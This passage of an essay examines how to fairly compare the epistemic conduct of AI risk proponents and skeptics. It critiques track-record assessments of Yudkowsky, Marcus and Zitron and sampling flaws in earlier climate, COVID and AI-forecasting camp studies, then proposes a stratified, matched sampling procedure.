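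Garfinkel considered only the first two examples clear-cut. He called the examples "cherry-picked" in their heading and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. One commenter on the LessWrong link-post asked why, in that case, he hadn't chosen examples fairly. In a footnote, Garfinkel argued that cherry-picking is normally bad but may be fair when the person being judged is already highly respected and often mentions his own successes. This is reasonable for readers who have heard about the successes but not the failures. It doesn't help someone compare Yudkowsky with a skeptic unless they know the skeptic's successes and failures equally well.

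After a long discussion of the post, Garfinkel wrote that not explaining how he had found the examples was a significant oversight. A few years earlier, he had read old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the history of the field, and came to think that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. When he decided to write about this, he used the first examples that came to mind. He then realized that he could not show these were Yudkowsky's main beliefs, and that with more thought he might have added some that had held up better. He did not want to spend the time on a full accounting, so he dropped the claim that the examples were representative and labeled them cherry-picked.

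Readers need this history to judge how much the examples prove. If a writer has made 300 predictions and a critic searches for six bad ones, the critic will find them even if the writer is right 98 percent of the time. But if the writer has based his career on seven or eight predictions and six were bad, he is usually wrong about what matters most to him. The six examples could be called cherry-picked in either case. Garfinkel began with something like the second case in mind but found he could not establish it.

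A hand-picked list of misses can still show overconfidence if the person was confident enough. Someone who is right to be 99 percent sure of each prediction will be wrong about one time in 100. Three misses would be normal among 300 such predictions, but the chance of three among 20 is only about 1 in 1,000. To use this argument against Yudkowsky, a critic would need to know how sure he was and how many equally confident predictions he had made. The evidence on his confidence is mixed. He called 2010 a guess and said "probably" about his own AI, but he also wrote that people were virtually certain to misuse nanotechnology deliberately.

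### The high school essay

Some readers thought it unfair to bring up the nanotechnology prediction at all, because Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he last revised the essay that contained it. One compared it to the kind of dumb high school essay that almost anybody might have written.

Garfinkel did not accept the comparison. Few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organization and spend years trying to prevent it. The old prediction also closely resembled the current one, since in both, an emerging technology soon causes human extinction. He added that he knows many people in their early twenties and expects their work to improve but their style of thinking to stay the same.

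This is a good reason to include the essay, but the essay doesn't show how often Yudkowsky makes such mistakes, because Garfinkel chose examples that suggested a tendency toward dramatic and overconfident predictions. He acknowledged that someone might be able to compile a similar list for any public intellectual. The natural way to check would be to compile lists for several others, chosen in advance.

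The sixth example, about failing to admit mistakes, needs a different kind of evidence. A critic can prove an error by quoting it, but to prove that someone never corrected it, he has to search everything the person wrote afterward. Garfinkel said he had not read all of Yudkowsky's writing. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had disowned his pre-2002 views dozens of times. Garfinkel replied that he had mentioned this, and that the disavowals were mainly about being slow to see the danger of misaligned AI, which is a different mistake from being overconfident about dates. Garfinkel and the commenter disagreed partly about what counts as admitting an error, so an observer should decide that before starting to read.

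### Original thinkers and well-calibrated ones

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the method of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* in a comment on the post. He argued that when nobody could write a similar post about another researcher, it was almost always because that researcher had never made large claims. In a new field, he wrote, a mixed track record is "the price of entry". Searching people's records for bad predictions therefore favors those who make few large claims.

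Ngo added that the method also favors people who report what they believe after taking everyone else's opinion into account. Suppose a researcher's own arguments suggest a 60 percent chance of catastrophe, but most of her colleagues say 5 percent, so her estimate after weighing both is 20 percent. If she publishes the 60 percent, she may look reckless, while a colleague who repeats the average looks careful. Ngo feared that people would end up deferring to others who were themselves deferring, and by Goldman's arithmetic, agreement of that kind adds no evidence.

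Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker, but answered that originality does not by itself mean that someone's probabilities deserve unusual weight. For example, the first person to take seriously the idea that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory is not necessarily the best judge of whether it did. Pioneers may become attached to their ideas, and they may have been early because they were more confident than the evidence justified. Garfinkel thought that people who were dismissive at first and later persuaded gave better evidence of an open mind, such as Holden Karnofsky, who publicly doubted the case for AI risk, changed his mind, and then wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong.

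A person is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70 percent of the events she calls 70 percent likely occur. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is systematically overconfident. He would correct for this and still give Yudkowsky's general outlook a lot of weight, because he thinks few people have developed a coherent outlook of their own. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the probabilities themselves matter for making decisions. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, but in one out of two if the chance is 50 percent.

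A comparison of epistemic conduct doesn't have to settle how much to defer to Yudkowsky. Stating uncertainty accurately is a marker of good conduct, unlike originality, so Ngo's praise for Yudkowsky's ideas doesn't answer the charge of overconfidence. But Ngo is right that people who make no large claims avoid being tested on their forecasts, so an observer should leave their forecasting score blank rather than give them full marks.

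### Marcus's record under the same tests

Several assessors have examined the record of Gary Marcus, who is closer to the skeptics on whether AI could escape human control, and each chose different parts of it.

Marcus posted seven short predictions for 2024 and later said that all seven had come true. In 2025 he asked Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, to criticize them. Marcus had therefore chosen the sample, but Habryka chose to grade it by writing the opposite of each prediction and asking which version fit the facts better.

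| Marcus's prediction for 2024 | Habryka's score | Reason or point in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models as good as GPT-4 | 0.35 | Habryka counted more than 20 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Whether models that reason before answering, such as OpenAI's o3, were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Habryka found the prediction vague but accepted it |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 | The leading companies had stayed much the same |
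| No robust solution to hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) | 1 | None |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Whether trying AI out counts as adopting it |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Whether the profits of the chip maker Nvidia count |

The total is 3.25 out of 7, although Habryka said a score of 4 or perhaps even 5 would not be crazy. Marcus called the grading uncharitable and biased. He said that he had taken a risk with his GPT-5 prediction when nearly everyone expected the model soon, that proofs of concept are not adoption, and that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits. He said he would respond in more detail to a balanced study of his predictions over time that went back to his 1998 article.

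Marcus has a point about GPT-5, which didn't arrive before January 2025 even though a prediction market in January 2024 gave it a 76 percent chance of doing so. But he also predicted "no massive advance", and if o3 was one, he was only half right. Several commenters proposed partial credit. The scores could range from 3.25 to 7 without anyone cheating, because the predictions were a few words long and graders had to decide what they meant.

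Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* (2025) used a different part of the record. Marcus had published lists of easy problems that OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and Todd pointed out that the next model could solve most of each list. This sample includes only limitations that AI later overcame. It is also unclear how many of them show that Marcus was wrong. In 2020 he had called GPT-2's failures a sign that it was time to consider investing in other approaches, which doesn't imply that no later model would solve the same problems.

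Scott Alexander used the same lists in 2022, and he quotes Marcus's answer in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. Marcus agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. He may be correct, since a model can learn the answers to published problems without becoming reliable in general. But if solving the examples doesn't count against his claim, Marcus should say what evidence would.

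The largest assessment of Gary Marcus's record came out in March 2026. davegoldblatt reports in *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* that it covers all 474 posts Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT extracted 2,218 claims from them and graded the claims against the evidence as of March 2. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and he did best on specific technical criticisms.

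Covering every post avoids cherry-picking but also brings in trivial claims. Readers in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces objected that many of the claims marked as supported are banal or are not predictions. One is that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. No human checked the verdicts, and davegoldblatt conceded that the files do not record the evidence for each one. Language models were also grading claims about language models. Still, the pattern across topics is informative. The models marked 57 percent of 120 claims about hallucination as supported, and 41 percent of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted.

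Someone who compares Garfinkel's six examples with davegoldblatt's conclusions will think the skeptic has the better record, and someone who compares Todd's list with the successes Yudkowsky likes to mention will think the opposite. In both cases, the assessor selects one person's failures and looks at the other's record more generously.

Choosing whose record to examine can also introduce bias. *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked for suggestions, and one commenter said he could name Marcus, but only because Marcus disagreed with him and he expected Marcus to look bad. The commenter asked for a more random choice.

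Luu describes his selection more openly in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026). Zitron is a writer who is skeptical about AI's abilities and finances more than about extinction. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions without asking for good or bad ones, checked them against the original posts, and dropped those that were unfalsifiable or trivially true. He found nearly all the rest wrong. For example, Zitron had said that someone at Google should lose his job for forecasting 500 million users for its Gemini AI, which later reached 750 million. Luu's list could still be biased, because ChatGPT may be more likely to produce predictions that people have already mocked.

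A critic can make a correct prediction look wrong by quoting only half of it. Luu also checked a rival list, posted in a Reddit forum for enthusiasts of faster AI progress, which included Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

Luu also distinguishes the accuracy of a person's predictions from the quality of their reasoning, which matters for judging conduct. A person could have sensible reasons for making the same failed predictions as Zitron, or bad reasons for predictions that all came true. Luu thinks Zitron's reasoning was bad too, but he had to read the arguments to find that out.

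### Four choices that change a grade

Short posts can make people look surer than their longer writing does. Marcus's seven predictions, for example, came with no probabilities or definitions. In his essay *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, however, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models but not the entire species, and that society should prepare even if there was only a 5 percent chance that he was wrong. An observer who awards a point for stating uncertainty would give it to the essay but not to the predictions. Papers may look better still, since coauthors and reviewers remove some mistakes. Social media posts are fair evidence about what a person tells the public, but comparing one side's posts with the other side's papers mostly shows how posts differ from papers.

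The choice of years also matters. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders wanted to exclude his earliest work, while Marcus wanted his critics to go back to 1998. Recent statements reveal more about how someone argues now, but older ones are more likely to have been proved right or wrong, which is why Garfinkel relied on them. An observer could use the last ten years for everyone, or the same stage of each person's career, as long as she decides before reading their statements. The period should be long enough to include corrections. If it ends soon after an error, she will miss the correction, and if it starts between the two, she will see the correction but not count the error.

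Unresolved predictions are harder to grade because the grader's own opinion may decide the result. Only two of Garfinkel's examples had clearly failed when he wrote. For the fourth and fifth, he relied on criticisms of Yudkowsky's arguments, and he told readers to disregard those two examples if they found the criticisms unfair. A novice looks at track records because she can't judge whether such criticisms are fair.

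The grade of an unresolved prediction can also change. In 2022 Garfinkel thought that Yudkowsky's forecast from the 2008 debate would very likely fail. The part about AI needing little computing power still looks wrong, but the part about AI rapidly improving itself is less settled, now that Amodei cites AI's role in speeding up its own development as a reason to slow down. Marcus's bubble predictions raise a similar problem. Someone in the discussion on frontpage quoted the dataset's statement that the crash had not come and added "yet". If Marcus gave no date, it is unfair to call the prediction false, but leaving it open forever would reward him for vagueness. It seems best to report unresolved predictions separately and state how many have a deadline.

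The last choice is whether to count errors or to divide them by the number of claims. Imagine two writers with the following records.

| | Prolific writer | Quiet writer |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable claims | 400 | 20 |
| Wrong claims | 60 | 6 |
| Error rate | 15 percent | 30 percent |

The prolific writer has made ten times as many errors, but his error rate is half the quiet writer's. A critic compiling a list of errors will find it much easier to fill one from the prolific writer's work. The quiet writer's rate is also less certain. If his 20 claims are a fair sample of his usual accuracy, his long-run error rate could easily be anywhere from about 15 to 52 percent.

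Error rates depend on which claims are counted. Suppose that 200 of the prolific writer's correct claims are trivial, such as "language models make mistakes", and that none of the quiet writer's are. Without the trivial claims, the prolific writer has 60 errors in 200, or 30 percent, the same as the quiet writer. Error rates also depend on how hard the claims are to get right. The investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues graded 59 forecasts from past editions of their annual State of AI Report (2026) and found that 31 (53 percent) had come true. They note that someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well without saying anything informative. A fairer test would compare each forecast with what other people expected at the time, as the prediction market makes possible for Marcus's claim about GPT-5.

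Counting repeated claims only once can change the rate again. Suppose that 45 of the prolific writer's 60 errors are the same forecast, made in 45 different posts, and that he never repeated a correct claim. If the forecast counts once, he has 16 errors among 156 nontrivial claims, or about 10 percent, which is the better measure of how accurate his opinions are. But the other 44 posts are still evidence about his conduct, especially if he kept repeating the forecast without answering a public refutation.

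## How earlier comparisons of rival camps chose their people

Several research teams have compared rival camps in debates over AI, climate change and COVID-19 by listing people from each side and measuring something about them. Like Ruth and Anders, they had to find names for both sides, and their critics have mostly attacked how they chose them. None of the four studies discussed here measured epistemic conduct as its main outcome, although the one on AI recorded some of it.

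### Superforecasters and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The institute recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might.

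Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The other two were experts in relevant fields. All 11 concerned participants were experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended them, as had others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

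For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, due by 2030, would change people's minds about the risk through 2100.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 9 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Median risk estimate at the start | 0.10 percent | 25 percent |
| Median risk estimate at the end | 0.12 percent | 20 percent |
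| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

The concerned group lowered its estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics raised theirs from 0.10 percent by only 0.02 points. If these changes are used to judge open-mindedness, it is fairer to compare odds, because someone who starts at 0.10 percent has no room to come down by 5 points. The concerned group's odds fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the skeptics' rose by about a fifth. By this measure neither group moved much, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. One of the best cruxes they found would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

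Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the skeptics tended to spend more time on each question, were more likely to meet deadlines, and answered more emails, which suggested that they might be more conscientious. A reader could easily conclude from this that AI risk skeptics as a group work harder at getting things right.

Recruitment explains the difference at least as well. People become superforecasters by answering many questions over many months, so anyone who dislikes that kind of work or keeps missing deadlines tends to drop out. The concerned experts had not gone through a similar filter. The experts may also have needed fewer hours, since someone who already works on AI risk has less background reading to do.

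The institute had no concerned superforecasters and only two skeptical experts, so it could not separate the effect of the camp from the effect of the recruitment. Rosenberg and colleagues raise conscientiousness only as a question for future research, alongside a suggestion from early reviewers that the concerned group might be more open to new experiences.

The skeptics in this study also differed from well-known skeptics such as LeCun, Andreessen and Bender, who did not become prominent by giving probabilities on hundreds of questions to be scored later. The median skeptic in the study gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, slightly above the concerned group's 88 percent. The skeptics also gave a 30 percent chance that AI will do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, against 40 percent for the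 concerned group. Many of them considered their own estimates of existential risk worryingly high. If we classified people by whether they think the risk deserves a large effort now, instead of by the percentage they give, some of these skeptics might count as proponents.

Rosenberg and colleagues came closest to measuring conduct when they had each group summarize the other's arguments. They judged that both groups did this well, but a reader who commented on the researchers' summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first point in the concerned group's own account, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely.

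The concerned group put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting. Readers also disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One commenter asked whether the concerned experts reason this way about everything or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas someone who expects no break can just cite the past. If that is right, marking people down for long arguments partly penalizes them for what they believe.

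In September 2025, the institute published a follow-up on some forecasts from a larger tournament it ran in 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent. On MATH, a test of competition problems, the superforecasters had given the result that AI achieved a 9.3 percent chance, and the experts 21.4 percent. Across all the settled questions, on AI and other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

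Superforecasters, who made up most of the skeptic group, did better than the experts on hours and deadlines, worse on AI progress, and about the same on forecasting in general. We can't learn much from these comparisons about skeptics who aren't superforecasters.

### Petition signers and IPCC authors

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010), in *Expert credibility in climate change*, sorted 1,372 climate researchers by their public declarations. They counted 903 as convinced that human emissions had caused much of the recent warming and 472 as unconvinced, with three people in both groups. They also counted each person's climate papers and the citations to their four most-cited papers. The main comparison included only people with at least 20 climate papers.

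"Expert Credibility in Climate Change" (2010) found that 97 to 98 percent of the most actively publishing climate researchers were convinced of human-caused climate change, and that the unconvinced had substantially less expertise and prominence. On average, convinced researchers had written about twice as many climate papers as unconvinced ones.

The two lists were compiled differently. Co-author Jim Prall's web page *Links to source documents* gives five sources for the convinced camp. Four are public letters and declarations from 2006 to 2008, with 37 to 212 signers each. The fifth and largest is the list of 619 contributors to the physical science volume of the 2007 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The names in the unconvinced camp all came from statements and petitions, dating back to 1992, that expressed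 some form of skepticism.

People contribute to an IPCC report because of their scientific work but sign a petition because of their opinions. The IPCC contributors would therefore probably have more published papers than the signers even if opinion and expertise were unrelated. The 20-paper threshold reduces this problem, because it applies to both sides, but does not remove it.

Anderegg, Prall and colleagues (2010) replied to this and other criticisms on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. They acknowledged that they had assumed the IPCC contributors were convinced, but argued that people who rejected the report's main conclusions would probably have withdrawn their names. Of the 619 contributors, 117 had also signed one of the four convinced statements and only one had signed an unconvinced statement. The study counted the other 502, more than half of the convinced camp, as convinced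 only because they had contributed to the report. Their best response was to repeat the analysis using only people who had signed a statement, which gave similar results.

Even the signers were not quite comparable. Two of the four letters on the convinced side came from members of the Canadian Meteorological and Oceanographic Society, so most of their signers were probably already working in the field. The statements on the convinced side also went back only to 2006, while a skeptical statement from 1992 could put someone on the unconvinced list. One researcher complained that the study had misclassified him because of his 1992 signature. Anderegg and colleagues answered that reclassifying him would strengthen their result, because he was the only unconvinced researcher among the top 50.

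Saffron O'Neill and Maxwell Boykoff objected in a letter to the journal that broad labels lump together people with very different views. *Reply to O'Neill and Boykoff* (Anderegg, Prall and Harold, 2010) defended the classification as objective. On RealClimate, the team compared its two groups to Democrats and Republicans, who also disagree among themselves, and pointed out that only three of the 1,372 researchers were in both groups, two of them by mistake. The small overlap is good evidence that the groups were distinct, but it can't show how many researchers belonged in neither.

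A survey can reach those people. Anderegg and colleagues cite one by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman (2009), who put the same questions to 3,146 earth scientists. In that survey, 75 of 77 active climate researchers (97 percent) thought human activity was a significant factor in changing temperatures. With so few people, the true figure could easily be a few points lower. But Doran and Zimmerman used the same method to find people on both sides, which Anderegg and colleagues did not.

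Applying the same selection rule to both sides can leave one of them almost empty. Some critics of the study by Anderegg and colleagues thought it should have counted only researchers who specialize in detecting climate change and attributing it to human activity. Anderegg and colleagues replied that this would greatly shrink the convinced group and leave virtually nobody in the unconvinced one. Similarly, sampling only people who have published papers on AI safety would yield few AI risk skeptics to compare with the proponents.

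Some skeptics said they had fewer papers because journals suppressed their work. Anderegg and colleagues replied that the skeptics also had weaker backgrounds, since 30 percent of a sample of the unconvinced had no documented doctorate in a natural science, against an estimated 5 percent of mainstream climate scientists. But this comparison again used unequal lists. The mainstream sample came from a survey of people who had published in journals that feature climate research. Almost anyone who publishes in such journals has a doctorate, whatever they think about the climate, while a petition may also attract engineers and economists.

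In *What do climate scientists think?* (Gavin and Eric 2010), the climate scientists Gavin Schmidt and Eric Steig considered the study's rankings reasonable if nobody made too much of small differences. They doubted that every signer of a letter believed every sentence in it. They also distinguished letters that people signed voluntarily from lists that opponents or allies compiled, such as one assembled for a US senator from selected quotations. They warned that an observer who goes beyond what people have declared about themselves is on "very thin ice".

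### The most visible contrarians and the most cited scientists

*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared 386 climate contrarians with 386 scientists to find out whether the media give contrarians more attention than their scientific standing deserves. The selection relied partly on a list that other people had compiled.

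The contrarians came from three sources. Some had spoken at conferences of the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. Some were lead authors of a 2015 report that Heartland helped produce as a rival to the IPCC's. The rest had profiles on DeSmog, a website that documents what it considers climate disinformation. The scientists were the 386 people with the most citations in a database of about 200,000 papers on climate change.

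Petersen and colleagues searched roughly 100,000 English-language media articles from 2000 to 2016 for these 772 names. They repeated the count for 30 mainstream outlets. They also repeated it for a smaller group of 224 contrarians with at least one paper in the database, matched with the 224 most-cited scientists.

| People and outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Contrarians compared with scientists |
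|---|---|---|---|
| All 386, all outlets | 26,072 | 17,530 | 49 percent more |
| All 386, mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 | 0.8 percent more |
| 224 with papers, all outlets | 16,670 | 15,896 | 5 percent more |
| 224 with papers, mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 | 28 percent fewer |

(The paper gives the third difference as 1 percent, but its own counts come to about 5. It expresses the last one as a lead of 38 percent for the scientists.)

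The first row became the headline result, but it changes a great deal when people without climate papers are excluded. Many of those people were politicians. UC Merced's press release, *Media Creates False Balance on Climate Science, Study Shows*, named the senator James Inhofe and the former secretary of state Rex Tillerson. Newspapers write about senators regardless of how much the senators know about the climate. According to the team's dataset, *Juxtaposition of climate change contrarians and scientists in the media* (2019), the search looked for a person's full name together with the word "climate", so an article about Inhofe and the political climate in Washington might also have matched.

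Two critics who objected to the politicians had an interest in the matter. *Climate Study Urges Blacklisting of Contrarians* comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), which campaigns against climate regulation. Curry, who wrote *The latest travesty in ‘consensus enforcement’* (2019), was on the contrarian list herself. But her main point is sound: if the contrarian list includes politicians, the other side should include people such as Al Gore and Greta Thunberg. She also noted that the scientists' list omitted Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist who appears in the media very often. A commenter on Curry's post suggested comparing contrarians with prominent people in Greenpeace, which would at least match campaigners with campaigners.

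Curry also found that the list of contrarians wrongly included Scott Denning, a climate scientist who had defended the mainstream view at a Heartland conference. He was listed because he had spoken there, regardless of what he said. Petersen and colleagues also counted articles that dismissed a person as well as those that quoted him respectfully, so a blog that attacked contrarians every week would have added to the contrarians' total.

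Other critics objected to the paper's purpose. In *Nature Communications Creates a Scientist Blacklist*, Wood called it a demand for censorship because Petersen and colleagues urged journalists to give contrarians less attention. This objection to their recommendation would apply equally to a study with perfect samples.

In *Addendum*, Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020) explained how they had compiled the lists but did not change them. Heartland and the rival report had supplied 226 of the contrarians, and DeSmog the other 160. Eight names had qualified for both lists, some because the database had confused people with similar names and a few because they belonged to highly cited scientists who had associated with contrarian views. The team kept all eight as contrarians and said moving them would not change the main findings. Keeping them there partly supports Curry's complaint that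 the team had removed her and others from the list of top scientists.

More importantly, the addendum changed what the team claimed. Petersen and colleagues wrote that they had not simply set out to show that contrarians get more media attention or that scientists have more authority in science. They said either finding would be "tautological" given how they had selected the two groups. This is a large concession, because the 49 percent figure in the original abstract is a finding of that kind.

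They said the study was really about the relation between the two measures. The 224 published contrarians averaged 15.4 media articles per scientific paper, while the 224 top scientists averaged 1.04. But the selection affects this ratio too. Suppose a single group of researchers has no camps, and publicity is unrelated to the number of papers. If we call the most publicized tenth "contrarians" and the most published tenth "scientists", the "contrarians" will have many more media articles per paper, only because of how we chose the two groups.

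The team tried to deal with this by calculating the ratio for the 162 less-cited scientists on its list, and got 1.66. But these scientists were also among the 386 most cited in a field of tens of thousands, so they had the same advantage in papers. A better test would compare contrarian and mainstream scientists drawn from the same database without regard to fame or citations.

### Two declarations on COVID-19

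The epidemiologist John Ioannidis worked with more closely matched lists. In October 2020, two groups of scientists published opposing statements on how to handle the pandemic. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed protecting vulnerable people while everyone else returned to normal life. The John Snow Memorandum called this dangerous and argued for keeping infections low throughout the population. Each named a short list of key signatories and then collected thousands more.

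Ioannidis wanted to test the common belief that the Great Barrington Declaration was a minority view among experts. In *Citation Impact and Social Media Visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow Signatories for COVID-19 Strategy* (2022), he checked how many key signatories on each side were among the most-cited authors in their fields and how many Twitter followers they had.

| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
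|---|---|---|
| Key signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Among the most-cited in their fields | 21 (45 percent) | 15 (44 percent) |
| With a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 (40 percent) | 34 (100 percent) |
| With more than 50,000 followers, April 2021 | 3 (6 percent) | 10 (29 percent) |

He also drew 30 scientists at random from each of the longer lists and found five highly cited people on the Great Barrington side and three on the memorandum's. With samples this small, a gap of at least two would appear more than half the time even if both lists had the same share of highly cited people. He concluded that each document had the support of many excellent scientists, and that the memorandum's stronger presence on social media may have made it look like the dominant view.

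These lists match better than those in the climate studies, because everyone on them had signed a statement on the same question in the same month. But the organizers of each statement chose its key signatories, and they may have looked in different places. All 34 key signatories of the memorandum used Twitter. If the organizers found many of them there, the gap in followers reflects how they were recruited rather than a trait of scientists who agreed with the memorandum. Ioannidis also counted followers at least six months after the statements appeared, by which time the dispute had made some of the signatories better known.

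Ioannidis started by asking whether the declaration was a minority view, but the study doesn't answer that question. Like the Oregon Petition, both lists contain only people who signed, so neither shows how common its view is among experts. To find out, he would have needed to survey experts from a single list.

Critics also pointed out that he had used the "Kardashian index", which compares a scientist's Twitter following with the number expected from their citations. The biologist Neil Hall had proposed it in 2014 as a joke about scientific celebrity. Ioannidis was not a neutral observer. He had criticized lockdowns and had written a well-known study of infection rates with Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote the declaration. His choices therefore deserve careful checking, but the citation counts come from a public database and anyone can repeat them. A weightier objection is that the key signatories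 came from 30 scientific fields, and a high rank in one of them doesn't make someone an expert on epidemics.

### Different frames for the two sides

These studies share a fault, though it is milder in the last one. The researchers, or the organizers whose lists they used, found the people on each side in different ways, and the difference was related to what the study measured. The forecasting project recruited one side for their forecasting records and the other through personal recommendations, then noticed a difference in work habits. Anderegg and colleagues took many of the convinced from a scientific report and then counted scientific papers, while Petersen and colleagues took contrarians from public controversies and then counted publicity.

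We can ask of each result whether it would still hold if both sides had come from the same frame. Some of them probably would:

- Rosenberg and colleagues showed that informed people can argue about AI risk for weeks and hardly converge. This needs no claim about who is typical of either camp, because one such group is enough to show that it can happen. The difference in diligence, on the other hand, can't be separated from the recruitment.
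- The overwhelming agreement that Anderegg and colleagues found among active climate researchers survives, because surveys that asked everyone the same question found it too. The skeptics' lower expertise also survives in part, since it remained when the team set aside IPCC authorship, but nobody should rely on its exact size.
- The 49 percent figure in Petersen and colleagues doesn't survive. A narrower result does, because the people stay the same when we compare one kind of outlet with another. Outside the 30 mainstream outlets, the contrarians appeared in about 57 percent more articles than the scientists (23,590 against 15,067), while inside them the two groups were level. The smaller groups of 224 show the same pattern, with the contrarians 10 percent ahead outside the mainstream and 28 percent behind inside it. So mainstream outlets were relatively kinder to these particular scientists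 than other outlets were.
- Ioannidis's finding that the two sets of key signatories were about equally well cited holds as a description of those 81 people. It can't be extended to everyone who agreed with them.

A direct study of conduct would need the same care, and the nearest example from climate science looked at only one camp. In *Learning from Mistakes in Climate Research* (2016), Rasmus Benestad and colleagues tried to reproduce the results of 38 papers that rejected the mainstream view of global warming. They found recurring faults, such as leaving out relevant data and using unsuitable statistical methods. These faults are much better markers than citations or followers because they concern how people handle evidence. But Benestad and colleagues did not choose the papers at random or test a matching set of mainstream papers the same way. They showed that those 38 papers had serious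 problems, but not how much more often such problems occur on one side than the other.

No published study seems to have scored a comparable sample of AI risk proponents and skeptics on how they answer objections, correct errors and state uncertainty. The closest is the forecasting institute's exercise in summarizing opponents' arguments, which involved 22 people, nine of whom were included for their exceptional forecasting ability.

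## A better sampling procedure, worked through with numbers

Suppose that Ruth and Anders, whose hand-picked names gave them opposite verdicts, want to compare two much larger camps, and agree on a procedure before either of them reads anything. A sound comparison would take them nine steps:

1. State the question.
2. Fix the rule of membership.
3. List the strata, which are subgroups such as academics or executives that they will sample separately.
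4. Draw names from the same sampling frame on both sides.
5. Match people by role.
6. Fix the markers and the period in advance.
7. Have coders score the statements without seeing names.
8. Report results for each stratum before any total.
9. Repeat the total with other weights.

### Choices to make before reading anyone

Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, argue that every quantitative study needs a precisely stated estimand, the quantity it sets out to estimate, defined without reference to any statistical model. "Which side argues better?" doesn't specify one. Ruth and Anders could ask how well the average member of each camp behaves, how well the people in the newspapers behave, or whether proponents and skeptics in the same kind of job behave differently. All three questions are reasonable, but the same data can yield different answers to them, so Ruth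 and Anders should choose one before they know which answer they would like. The choice also determines in which of the five senses their exemplars must represent a camp.

Researchers could count as a proponent anyone who has said in public that the risk deserves a large effort now, and as a skeptic anyone who has said in public that it doesn't. Their sampling frame should be a list that people get onto in the same way whichever side they take. It might contain everyone who, during two chosen years, testified about AI to a national legislature, wrote about its dangers in one of 20 named newspapers, or spoke about them at one of ten named conferences. The researchers would compile this list before sorting the names into camps, so that they don't draw each side from a different place, as most earlier comparisons did.

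A shared frame can still be unfair, for instance if newspapers favor angry writers more when they publish skeptics than when they publish proponents. Ruth and Anders could at least detect this by checking whether the skeptics they found in newspapers score lower than those they found at conferences.

They need strata because a simple random draw can miss a small group. A group that makes up 5 percent of a camp has a 36 percent chance of being absent from a random sample of 20 people. The strata have to cover everyone without overlapping, so they need a rule for assigning LeCun, who criticizes current methods and also runs a laboratory, to a single stratum. Within each stratum they should draw names at random. If they filled each stratum's quota with people who came to mind, the proportions would be right, but Ruth would still choose skeptics she had seen on television.

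Ruth and Anders should also match people by role, comparing executives with executives and academics with academics. Executives have to think about lawyers, press officers and investors, while professors have to think about tenure and referees. If one camp contains more executives, a comparison of the camps partly measures how executives differ from professors. In the review *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, Stuart (2010) explains that using comparison groups with similar characteristics reduces this kind of bias when a randomized experiment is impossible. But Ruth and Anders shouldn't match on reputation for fairness, because that would remove the difference they are looking for.

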